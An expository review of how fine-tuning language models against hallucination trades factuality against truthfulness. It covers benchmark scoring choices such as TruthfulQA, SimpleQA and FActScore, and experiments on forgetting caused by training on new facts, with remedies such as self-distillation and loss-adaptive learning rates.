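# Trade-offs Between Factuality and Truthfulness When Fine-Tuning Language Models Against Hallucination

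## Factuality, truthfulness and the ways each is scored

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It answers questions by producing a likely continuation, and some of what it produces is false. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. One common remedy is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further after pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. They use a smaller set of chosen examples, or a reward that favours some answers over others.

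Fine-tuning against hallucination can aim at factuality or truthfulness. A factuality objective trains a model to make more claims, or a larger share of claims, that agree with world knowledge. A truthfulness objective trains a model not to assert falsehoods, and the model may meet it by answering correctly, rejecting a misconception or declining to answer. Suppose someone asks a model where an obscure chemist was born. If it names the right town, it meets both objectives, and if it names a wrong one, it fails both. If it replies "I don't know", which the literature calls an abstention or a refusal, it asserts nothing false but supplies no fact. Training a model to abstain more can therefore improve truthfulness at the expense of factuality, and how large this trade-off looks depends a good deal on the scoring.

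### How authors use the words

The strict sense of truthfulness comes from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) in *TruthfulQA*, which introduced the best-known benchmark in this area. They call an answer truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement. "No comment" therefore counts as truthful, even when there is reason to think the model could have answered correctly, and so does a true but irrelevant remark. They point out that a model that always said "No comment" would be perfectly truthful.

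Other papers distinguish less strictly between factuality and truthfulness. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the two words interchangeably. They train small classifiers, which they call truthfulness probes, on a model's internal activity, using plain statements about cities, animals and chemical elements that are labelled true or false for "factuality". *TRACESTEER* (2026), a paper on steering language models away from hallucination, reports TruthfulQA scores as a measure of "factual reliability". Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, also treat TruthfulQA as a factuality test, and compare the model's answer with the reference answers.

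Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that TruthfulQA tests factuality rather than hallucination. They define a factual error as a conflict with an outside authority, and a hallucination as a conflict with the model's training text or the user's input. Suppose a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. The answer is out of date but matches the training text, so they do not count it as a hallucination. They would count it as one if the model described a bookshop that never existed. TruthfulQA asks mostly about popular misconceptions, which appear in the training text, so a model that repeats one makes a factual error but does not hallucinate under these definitions.

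The argument holds under this definition, but the definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom search a model's training text. Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. Under the wider definition at the start of this section, a repeated misconception also counts as a hallucination. Their distinction still matters for training because, as they note, abstention prevents hallucination but adds no factual knowledge.

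Faithfulness is a separate property, the agreement of a response with a source text supplied to the model, such as an article to summarise. A test can end up measuring faithfulness even when it supplies no source text. Many studies decide whether an answer is a hallucination by comparing it with a short reference answer. If the reference is a single name and the model gives that name plus a true detail, a judge told to look for support in the reference will mark the answer as hallucinated, while one told to look for falsehoods will pass it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tried both instructions on 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness. For most pairings of judge and model, asking about falsehoods brought the automatic labels closer to the human ones.

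### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. Lin and colleagues wrote them to draw out imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often state them in the training text. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot. The researchers tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it answered correctly every time, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. The set is therefore biased against GPT-3, though other model families of the time showed the same pattern of errors.

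In the main version, the model writes a short answer. A judge decides whether the answer as a whole is true and, separately, whether it is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The best version of GPT-3 gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, so nearly two thirds of its true answers were uninformative. A human participant gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and 87% of the participant's answers were both true and informative.

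Many later papers multiply the two percentages to get a single score. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) calls this product the benchmark's main metric, and *TRACESTEER* still reports it. The product can differ from the share of answers that are both true and informative. For GPT-3, 58% of answers were true and 63% were informative (21% true, 42% false), so the product is about 37%, well above the 21% that were both. For the human participant, both methods give 87%. The product overstates the performance of a model whose true answers are mostly uninformative, and truthfulness training can produce such a model.

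Human judges are expensive, so Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, known as GPT-judge, to label answers as true or false. It matched the human labels 90 to 96% of the time. OpenAI has since withdrawn the underlying model, and researchers now choose their own judges; *TRACESTEER* uses one of the Qwen models. Two papers' percentages for generated answers may therefore differ because of the judges rather than the models being tested.

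There is also a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing. The tester takes each listed answer in turn and computes how probable the model finds that exact string of words after the question. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) gives the usual definitions of the two scores:

- MC1 uses one true answer and several false ones. The model passes a question if the true answer gets the highest probability, and the score is the share of questions passed.
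- MC2 uses several true and several false answers. The tester rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and the score is the part that falls on the true answers, averaged over the questions.

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines MC2 differently, as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together receive more probability than the false ones. If the true answers to three questions receive 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90 of the probability, the usual MC2 is their average, 60%. Under the other definition the score is 33%, because the true answers receive more than half the probability on only one question. A reader who compares MC2 across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

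### SimpleQA, and one change scored in several ways

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as the day a certain album reached gold status. Question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had got wrong. An automatic grader marks each answer as a whole as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that hedges by naming two footballers when only one scored the goal is incorrect. Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. Wrong reference answers were one reason for *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned set of 1,000 prompts.

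The three grades (right, wrong and declined) let evaluators count a model's right and wrong answers separately. This matters because fine-tuning can change the two counts by different amounts. In an invented example, a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and declines 10. After fine-tuning, it gets 35 right and 20 wrong, and declines 45.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers among all questions | 40% | 35% |
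| Share not false: right or declined | 50% | 80% |
| Attempted accuracy: right answers among those attempted | 40 of 90, or 44% | 35 of 55, or 64% |
| Correct minus wrong | −10 | +15 |
| Wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly | 50 of 60, or 83% | 20 of 65, or 31% |

The training made the model worse by the first score and better by all the rest (on the last line, lower is better). Whether it was worth doing depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and minus *p* for an error. The model scores 40 − 50*p* before training and 35 − 20*p* after, so training improves the score if an error does more than a sixth as much harm as a correct answer does good. This threshold is low, but someone who checks every answer anyway might set *p* below it.

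Wei and colleagues also combine accuracy and attempted accuracy into an F-score, their harmonic mean. This equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the total number of questions and the number attempted. In the example, it rises only from 42 to 45% because the loss of correct answers offsets most of the benefit of avoiding errors. The F-score also rewards guessing, as they acknowledge. One more attempt with a chance *q* of success adds 2*q* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever *q* is more than half the current F-score. A model at 42% therefore gains by answering any question it has a one-in-four chance of getting right.

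Two models in their 2024 tests differed much as the invented model did before and after. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% incorrectly, and declined 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly, and declined 35%. GPT-4o has higher accuracy, but Claude has higher attempted accuracy (44.5% against 38.0%), and their F-scores are close, at 38.4% for GPT-4o and 35.0% for Claude. These scores don't establish which model could have answered more questions correctly, because nobody can tell how many of the declined questions Claude would have got right.

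Kulkarni and colleagues found the same problem with different metrics. Google's Gemma models, which tended to abstain, scored badly on a metric that measures similarity to the reference text but well on two that measure hallucinated content.

### Long answers

A biography or an explanation may contain thirty claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very informative. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that even sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims it did not. They instead score atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. The tester asks the model for a person's biography, splits the text into atomic facts, checks each against Wikipedia and calculates the share that is supported. The FActScore is the average of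 that share over all biographies. It measures factual precision, the share of the claims in a response that the evidence supports. ChatGPT scored 58%. An automatic version, in which language models split and check the text and add errors of their own, came within 2 percentage points of the human scores.

FActScore leaves abstentions out of its average, so ChatGPT lost no points for declining to write 14% of the biographies. The score also ignores the number of supported claims in a response, which several papers call informativeness. A model that writes three safe sentences about a politician can outscore one that writes a full page with two errors. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures precision, not recall. It also gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong birth date counts no more than a wrong middle name.

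*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of subjects than biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. It uses about 7,900 names of people, places, products and programs from real conversations between users and chatbots; 52% had no Wikipedia page. The tester asks the model for a paragraph on each and checks the paragraph's atomic facts against web pages collected beforehand. The ordinary score works like FActScore, while the strict score gives a response a point only if every fact in it is right and gives nothing for an abstention.

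The two scores rank models differently. Claude 3 Haiku came first on the ordinary score with 93.4%, just ahead of GPT-4o with 92.3%, but Haiku answered only 73% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 led on the strict score, although GPT-3.5 came fifth on the ordinary one. But the strict score is biased against long answers. If errors occurred at random and each fact had a 92% chance of being right, an answer with 27 facts would be free of error about one time in ten, and an answer with five facts about two times in three.

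Later methods try to reward detail directly. LongFact is a collection of open-ended prompts that call for long answers, which researchers usually score with SAFE, a method that checks each claim by web search. VeriScore first sets aside unverifiable statements, such as opinions, then checks the remaining claims against search results. Both methods score individual claims and, as Bang and colleagues describe them, combine precision with a form of recall. The tester sets *K*, the number of supported claims a good answer should contain. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

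With *K* at 32, an answer with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 90%, a recall of 56% and an F1 of 69%. An answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, has a precision of 75%, a recall of 94% and an F1 of 83%. The second answer scores higher even though it contains ten false or unsupported claims and the first contains two. The same thing happened in Bang and colleagues' tests of long answers, also with *K* at 32. Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 65% against 53% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, but Qwen had the higher F1, 60.1% to 58.5%, because it wrote more. If a model is trained on F1@K, a reported gain in factuality may therefore mostly reflect more detailed answers.

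### Three ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with finished answers, adjusting its weights to make each successive word of the answer more probable. The loss is minus the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's words, as in pretraining. The answers may come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. The loss is computed the same way whether an answer states a known claim, meaning one the model could already recall reliably before fine-tuning, or a new one.

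Preference training works on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better and one as worse. The most common form is direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, *r*(*y*) is the log of the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives to a response *y* and the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. The loss for a pair is −log σ(β[*r*(better) − *r*(worse)]), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can fall while the better response becomes less probable, provided the probability of the worse one drops faster. The pairs also reflect the preferences of the person or program that marked them, which may be for accuracy, caution or length.

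Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need ready-made answers for the model to imitate. The model writes a group of answers to one question, say eight, and a reward function scores each. Training subtracts the group's average from each score, usually divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If two correct answers score 1 and six wrong ones score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers become more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. Whether abstentions become more or less likely depends on the reward the designer gives them.

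### Why a multiple-choice score can stand still

In a small SFT experiment, Li and colleagues improved a model's score on the version of TruthfulQA where it writes its own answers, but not on the multiple-choice version. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on 5% of the questions, about forty, and tested it on others. The share of written answers that were true rose from 31.6 to 47.1%, while multiple-choice accuracy fell from 25.7 to 24.2%, a difference of about a dozen questions. The product of truth and informativeness rose only from 30.5 to 36.1%, which suggests that many of the newly true answers gave little information.

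Training can raise a model's truth score without changing its multiple-choice scores, because those compare only the probabilities of a fixed list of answers. Suppose a question has one false and one true answer on its list. Before training, the model gives the false answer a probability of 0.30, the true answer 0.10, and "I have no comment", which is not listed, 0.05. (Real probabilities for whole sentences are far smaller.) After training, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.03 and 0.60. The model used to write the false answer and now declines to answer, so its truth score on this question rises from 0 to 1. But the false answer is still three times as probable as the true one, so the model fails MC1 and has an MC2 of 0.25 both before and after training.

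Similarly, a model that does not abstain may learn to correct a misconception in its own words, in a long, friendly sentence unlike the terse one on the list, without necessarily making the listed answer more probable. The score adds up log probabilities word by word, which also puts longer listed answers at a disadvantage regardless of their content. Training can also shift probabilities among sentences the model would never have written, which changes MC2 but not the text users see. A flat multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning did not change a model's truthfulness, and a rising score is weak evidence that its answers improved.

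### Known flaws in TruthfulQA

Some of the reference answers are doubtful. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to pick the true answer from a pair for each of 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7. Another researcher answered 250 questions with access to the web, and 6% of those answers were scored as false. Lin and colleagues suspected haste in both cases.

Bang and colleagues object to the reference answer that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, because Thailand decriminalised the drug for a while after the benchmark came out. According to another reference answer, "WIKI" does not stand for anything, and a model that explains the word's Hawaiian origin can be marked wrong. For some questions the listed correct answer is a refusal, so any real reply counts as wrong. Bang and colleagues add that the questions have ended up in training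 data, which inflates scores.

They examined the errors of the large model Llama-3.1-405B and found more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, that MC1 had scored as wrong but the model may have had right. They found these by letting the model answer freely and comparing the results, so some of the discrepancy must come from the difference between writing an answer and ranking given ones, not from bad reference answers. Even so, it is much larger than the differences of a few points that fine-tuning papers often report.

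Another weakness of the multiple-choice format is that many of the false answers paraphrase one another, so a test-taker who sees the whole list can do well by choosing the odd one out, without knowing the subject. The benchmark's creators acknowledged this in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) and released a version with two options per question. The new version also corrects typos and drops outdated questions, according to *DISCO* (2025), which uses it. The creators believe older results are probably still valid because nearly all models do better with two options than with the full list, whereas a model that exploited the list should do worse. This is weak evidence, since guessing also succeeds far more often with two options. Papers that score each answer's probability separately, as the original procedure does, have a better defence because the model never sees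 the other options.

The two-option version also has cues that help identify the true answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six surface features of each answer, including length, hedging and number of negations, but not the question. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and with 62.5% accuracy when the negation count was left out. Negations help because 25% of the true answers open with one, against 6% of the false ones, according to the project's web page. Namjoo and colleagues admit that some of this is inevitable in a test about misconceptions, because the right response to a false premise is often "no". They also cite a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answer options alone.

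They therefore cut the set to 476 pairs on which the classifier does little better than chance. Fourteen existing models rank almost the same on the reduced set as on the full one (rank correlation 0.915), so the cues probably explain little of the difference between models. The cues could matter more when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because training on truthfulness data may well teach it to hedge more and to open with "No". On the full set, that change of style could raise its score with no gain in knowledge.

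## Fine-tuning on new facts and the loss of truthful answers

The most direct way to make a model more factual is to train it on correct answers to factual questions. Some of those answers will be new to the model, and by 2023 several researchers suspected that training a model to state facts for which it has no basis might teach it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in a controlled experiment.

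### Sorting questions by what the model knows

They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model without instruction training, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions about people, places and works. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each of which contained four solved examples. For each prompt they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word, and 16 more answers with some randomness in the choice of words. They then sorted the questions into four grades, a scheme they call SliCK:

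- Highly known (24% of questions): the top answer is right with all ten prompts.
- Maybe known (23%): the top answer is right with some prompts.
- Weakly known (17%): the top answer is never right, but at least one of the random ones is.
- Unknown (36%): no answer is right. Asked where Benedict is, the model offered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County.

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown examples, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions. The training answers did not help with these questions, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in pretraining. The researchers therefore treated a fall in test accuracy as a rise in hallucination.

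The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did almost no harm, and filtering them out barely changed the result. The harm came later, as the model learned them. A simple formula describes the relation well (R² = 0.86):

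accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half would lower accuracy by about 4 points. For such a set, accuracy actually fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of training, after 50 passes.

The four-point drop understates the damage because the test included many questions the model could never answer. The damage is clearer on the highly known questions. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown examples, accuracy on these questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% by the end of training.

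The harm also spread to kinds of question not in the training data. The training sets covered 12 relations, such as where a place is. On seven other relations, such as who founded an organisation, the formula's coefficient for unknown examples was still negative, though closer to zero (−3.0). Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

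They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, attempted accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. So it answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% without the change. It lost about 7 points of correct answers and avoided about 35 points of errors, which is worthwhile if an error does more than a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. With the change, longer training also didn't lower attempted accuracy, as it had before. All these results come from one model and from questions with very short answers.

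### Three explanations for the lost facts

Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, asked what causes the damage. They count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning and wrong afterward. They trained mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and set aside other highly known facts for testing. Accuracy on the known training facts shows whether the model has learned to answer in the right format, accuracy on the unknown ones whether it has learned new facts, and accuracy on the held-out ones whether it has kept the old facts.

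Held-out accuracy rose to 93% in the first pass or two, while the model picked up the format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on the known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96%, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the new format caused the drop. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended at 85 to 86% with the new facts and 95 to 97% without them. Accuracy fell more on facts graded "maybe known", from about 64% to 43% in the small model.

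Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations:

- Limited capacity. The model has room for only so many facts, and new ones push out old ones. The loss should then depend on how many facts are added, whatever they are about.
- Learned guessing. This is the habit that Gekhman and colleagues had proposed. The loss should appear whenever the training answers are unknown to the model, whatever names the questions contain.
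- Interference. The model represents similar names by similar patterns of internal activity, so a change to the answer for one name also shifts the answers for its neighbours. The loss should then be greatest where new and old names are most alike.

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned every new fact in both conditions, with training sets ranging from a thousand to a million facts. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. Neither limited capacity nor a general habit of guessing predicts this gap, since the number of new facts and the form of the training were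 the same.

They next replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of code, which gave four levels of likeness to real cities, from codes to fully name-like places. They measured likeness by the cosine similarity of the model's internal representations before any fine-tuning, where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was 0.45 for codes, 0.58 and 0.64 for the two mixtures, and 0.71 for fully name-like places. After 10,000 new facts, the corresponding losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. Replacing the real country names in the answers with invented or random ones made little difference. The loss was still 38 to 41 points after training on a million name-like places, and about 4 points after a million codes.

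The model's internal activity fits the same explanation. During training on name-like places, the representations of held-out places changed by about 11%, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between before and after. During training on codes, they changed by about 5%, all in the first pass, when the model was learning the format.

Kaplan and colleagues also give a mathematical account. They treat the model's store of facts as a matrix *W* that links each subject *x*, represented by a vector *k*ₓ (its key), to an answer *y*, represented by a vector *u*ᵧ. The score of an answer is *u*ᵧ · *Wk*ₓ, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new subject *j* with answer *a* changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

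η (*u*ᵧ · (*u*ₐ − ū)) × (*k*ⱼ · *k*ₕ)

where η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The first part depends only on the answers. The second is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the keys overlap, and the model forgets where Milan is once Greece overtakes Italy. Over many new facts, the chance of forgetting grows with *S*, the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old subject, and shrinks with the lead that the right answer had at the start.

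The account explains why similarity matters, but it doesn't fit all the results if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million codes with an average similarity of 0.45 give an *S* of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places give at most 10,000. The codes should therefore have done more damage than the places, but they did less. The true overlap of the codes may be much smaller than their measured similarity, since even unrelated words have fairly similar representations in many language models. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative.

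On balance, the evidence favours interference as the main reason models lose facts they knew. It is weaker evidence against learned guessing as a cause of other hallucinations. The model could reliably answer all the held-out questions, but a habit of guessing would show mostly on questions it couldn't answer, where the alternative is to abstain. A model might also learn to guess only about subjects that look like codes. That would also leave its answers about real places intact, but it would not explain why the representations moved. The invented places all came with the same question about countries, so the test also does not show why Gekhman and colleagues saw harm spread from one relation to another.

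### Freezing and self-distillation

If the damage comes from learning new facts, one remedy is to stop the model from learning them. Developers can try this with parameter freezing, which holds some of the model's weights fixed during training. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which carries information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word position separately. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention parts of the small model, it learned the format and kept its old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward parts gave nearly the same result as training everything.

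Freezing seems to work only because it keeps the model from learning new facts. When smaller parts of the feed-forward weights were trained, one part learned 9% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 92%, while another learned 24% and left it at 88%. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so training had to be restricted to one of the attention weight matrices. Freezing suits a developer who wants to change the format or style of a model's output and doesn't need the model to learn the facts in the training data.

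Self-distillation aims to keep the old facts and learn the new ones as well. It has three steps:

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the format.
2. Save a frozen copy of the model at this point, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together. At each word of a training example, compare the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word with those of the model in training, and add a penalty for the difference to the ordinary loss.

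The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible words, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the model's. It might seem that this would also prevent the model from learning new facts, since the teacher doesn't know them. But suppose the teacher puts Bergadena in Italy with probability 0.50, in Spain with 0.30 and in Greece with 0.02, and the training answer is Greece. If the penalty and the ordinary loss have equal weight, the total is lowest when Greece has 0.51, Italy 0.25 and Spain 0.15. Greece is now the top answer, and the other candidates keep their order. The ordinary loss alone would push Greece towards 1 and everything else towards 0, which is a larger change with more effect on neighbouring names. (Kaplan and colleagues also sharpen both sets of probabilities before comparing them, which changes these figures but not the outcome.)

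The table shows the results for the small model and includes, for comparison, three methods that restrict how the weights change. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that seem important for the known facts, and L2 regularisation penalises all changes equally.

| Training | Old facts (held out) | New facts |
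|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | 95.8% | none taught |
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Attention parts only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| L2 regularisation | 80.9% | 94.9% |

Attention-only training also did slightly worse on the task itself, scoring 94.6% on the known training questions compared with 99.0% for ordinary SFT. A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44% of the new ones. Self-distillation has an advantage because it constrains the model's answers rather than its weights. In the experiment with invented places, applying the distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable words at each position cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3. When the penalty was applied to 76 random words instead, forgetting stayed at about 10 points.

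Ordinary training data seldom consists of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the highest value in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. This is weak evidence, because the test had only 229 questions and accuracy rose before it fell, so ordinary SFT finished only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below its own starting point. A language model also compared the quality of each trained model's answers to 200 instructions with that of reference answers. It rated the trained model's answers higher 50.5% of the time for ordinary SFT, 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training. The difference between ordinary SFT and self-distillation is too small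 to separate them, since repeated tests of the unchanged model differed by up to 2 points.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

None of these experiments used a benchmark of truthfulness, but *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did. Its method, FINCH, takes smaller steps when the loss is high, without changing the loss function or the set of trainable weights.

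The reasoning starts from the size of a training step. In plain gradient descent, a step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient, so the log probability of any old answer changes by at most a constant times η times the length of the gradient, plus a smaller term. The gradient in turn depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the training answers, and its length is at most a constant times the square root of the loss *L*. Forgetting in one step, measured as the rise in the loss on old tasks, is therefore at most

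*C*₁η√*L* + *C*₂η²*L*

A rate proportional to 1/√*L* keeps the first and larger term constant. FINCH divides a base rate by the square root of a running average of the loss and caps the result. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the rate quadruples unless it reaches the cap. By contrast, ordinary schedules mostly lower the rate as training goes on.

The bound motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works, because actual forgetting may be far below the bound. The derivation also doesn't cover AdamW, the common optimiser that Prashant and colleagues used, which rescales each weight's update by the size of recent gradients.

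The experiment tested the method on Qwen3-4B with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model could not have learned about these authors before fine-tuning, but it scored 53.5% on the multiple-choice test about them even then, presumably from guessing and clues in the options. The table gives the score after training and the change in three other measures. It again includes LoRA, along with selective token masking (STM), which ignores training words to which the model assigns very low probability.

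| Training | New facts | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| STM | 53.8% | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

Models trained with FINCH learned as much as those trained with ordinary SFT, but their TruthfulQA scores fell only about a fifth as much. STM ignored the words that contained the new facts, so the model learned almost nothing and therefore changed little.

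In HaluEval, a model gets a question with one correct and one hallucinated answer and has to pick out the hallucinated one. A higher score means the model recognizes false answers better, but it doesn't necessarily write fewer of them. Prashant and colleagues calculated the Brier score by asking the model for its confidence in each TruthfulQA answer and averaging the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This score gets worse when a model makes more errors, even if its stated confidence stays the same. If that confidence were always 90%, 13.9 points more errors would add about 11 points to the score, which is most of the rise under ordinary SFT. By the same calculation, FINCH's 2.6-point increase in errors would explain only about 2 points of its 9.1-point rise. Most of FINCH's rise therefore probably comes from worse confidence estimates,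 and Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that FINCH does not fully preserve calibration.

Prashant and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, on which a model's score can change without a change in what it writes. Ordinary SFT also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, by 19.6 points, compared with 0.8 for FINCH. The lower TruthfulQA score may therefore reflect general damage to the model's knowledge or to its handling of multiple-choice questions, rather than a new tendency to repeat misconceptions.

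The comparison may also make FINCH look somewhat better than it is. For the other methods, the paper reports the settings that scored best on the new facts, regardless of forgetting. It also includes one low constant learning rate, which reached 65.8% on the new facts, but that rate was chosen to keep average forgetting on general tests below 2 points. A rate between this one and the best-scoring one might have done better than either. The pattern on TruthfulQA held in two other tasks. After training on chemistry questions, the score fell by 5.9 points with ordinary SFT and rose by 0.2 with FINCH. After training on instructions in Galician, it fell by 7.8 points with ordinary SFT and 4.0 with FINCH. However, the Brier score after the chemistry training got worse by 2.6 points with FINCH and only 1.4 with ordinary SFT.

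### Lost knowledge and changed format

A fine-tuned model can also fail a test because it has learned a new way of answering. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, found this to be the main damage when they trained three instruction-tuned models of about 4 billion parameters on new facts. They used 9,600 question–answer pairs from engineering texts and another 9,600 from biomedical articles published after the models' release. The answers in these pairs averaged about 30 tokens (words or parts of words), while the models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

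Averaged over the three models and two subjects, accuracy fell by 28 points on mathematics problems, 31 on programming, 36 on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard and 45 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about form. It fell by 0.4 points on MMLU, which was scored from the probabilities of the listed options. The typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. Prashant and colleagues also saw IFEval responses shrink to a third of their former length in their ordinary SFT run.

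The reasoning tasks allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from format. Of 1,620 answers from the original models, 1,154 were right, 370 were wrong and 96 could not be read by the scoring program. After ordinary SFT, the counts were 571, 328 and 721. Wrong answers decreased, so the entire drop in the score came from unreadable answers. Among readable answers, 76% were right before training and 64% after. By that measure, about 12 of the 36 points lost were due to reduced ability and the other 24 to format. This split is uncertain because the readable answers may have been to easier questions. Even the 12 points may not reflect lost knowledge, since a model that no longer writes out its working will reason less well.

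Learning the format can't explain the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured, because their control model learned the same format from known facts and forgot nothing. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is gone from the model. Kaplan and colleagues note that some errors may come from poorer recall of facts still stored in the weights.

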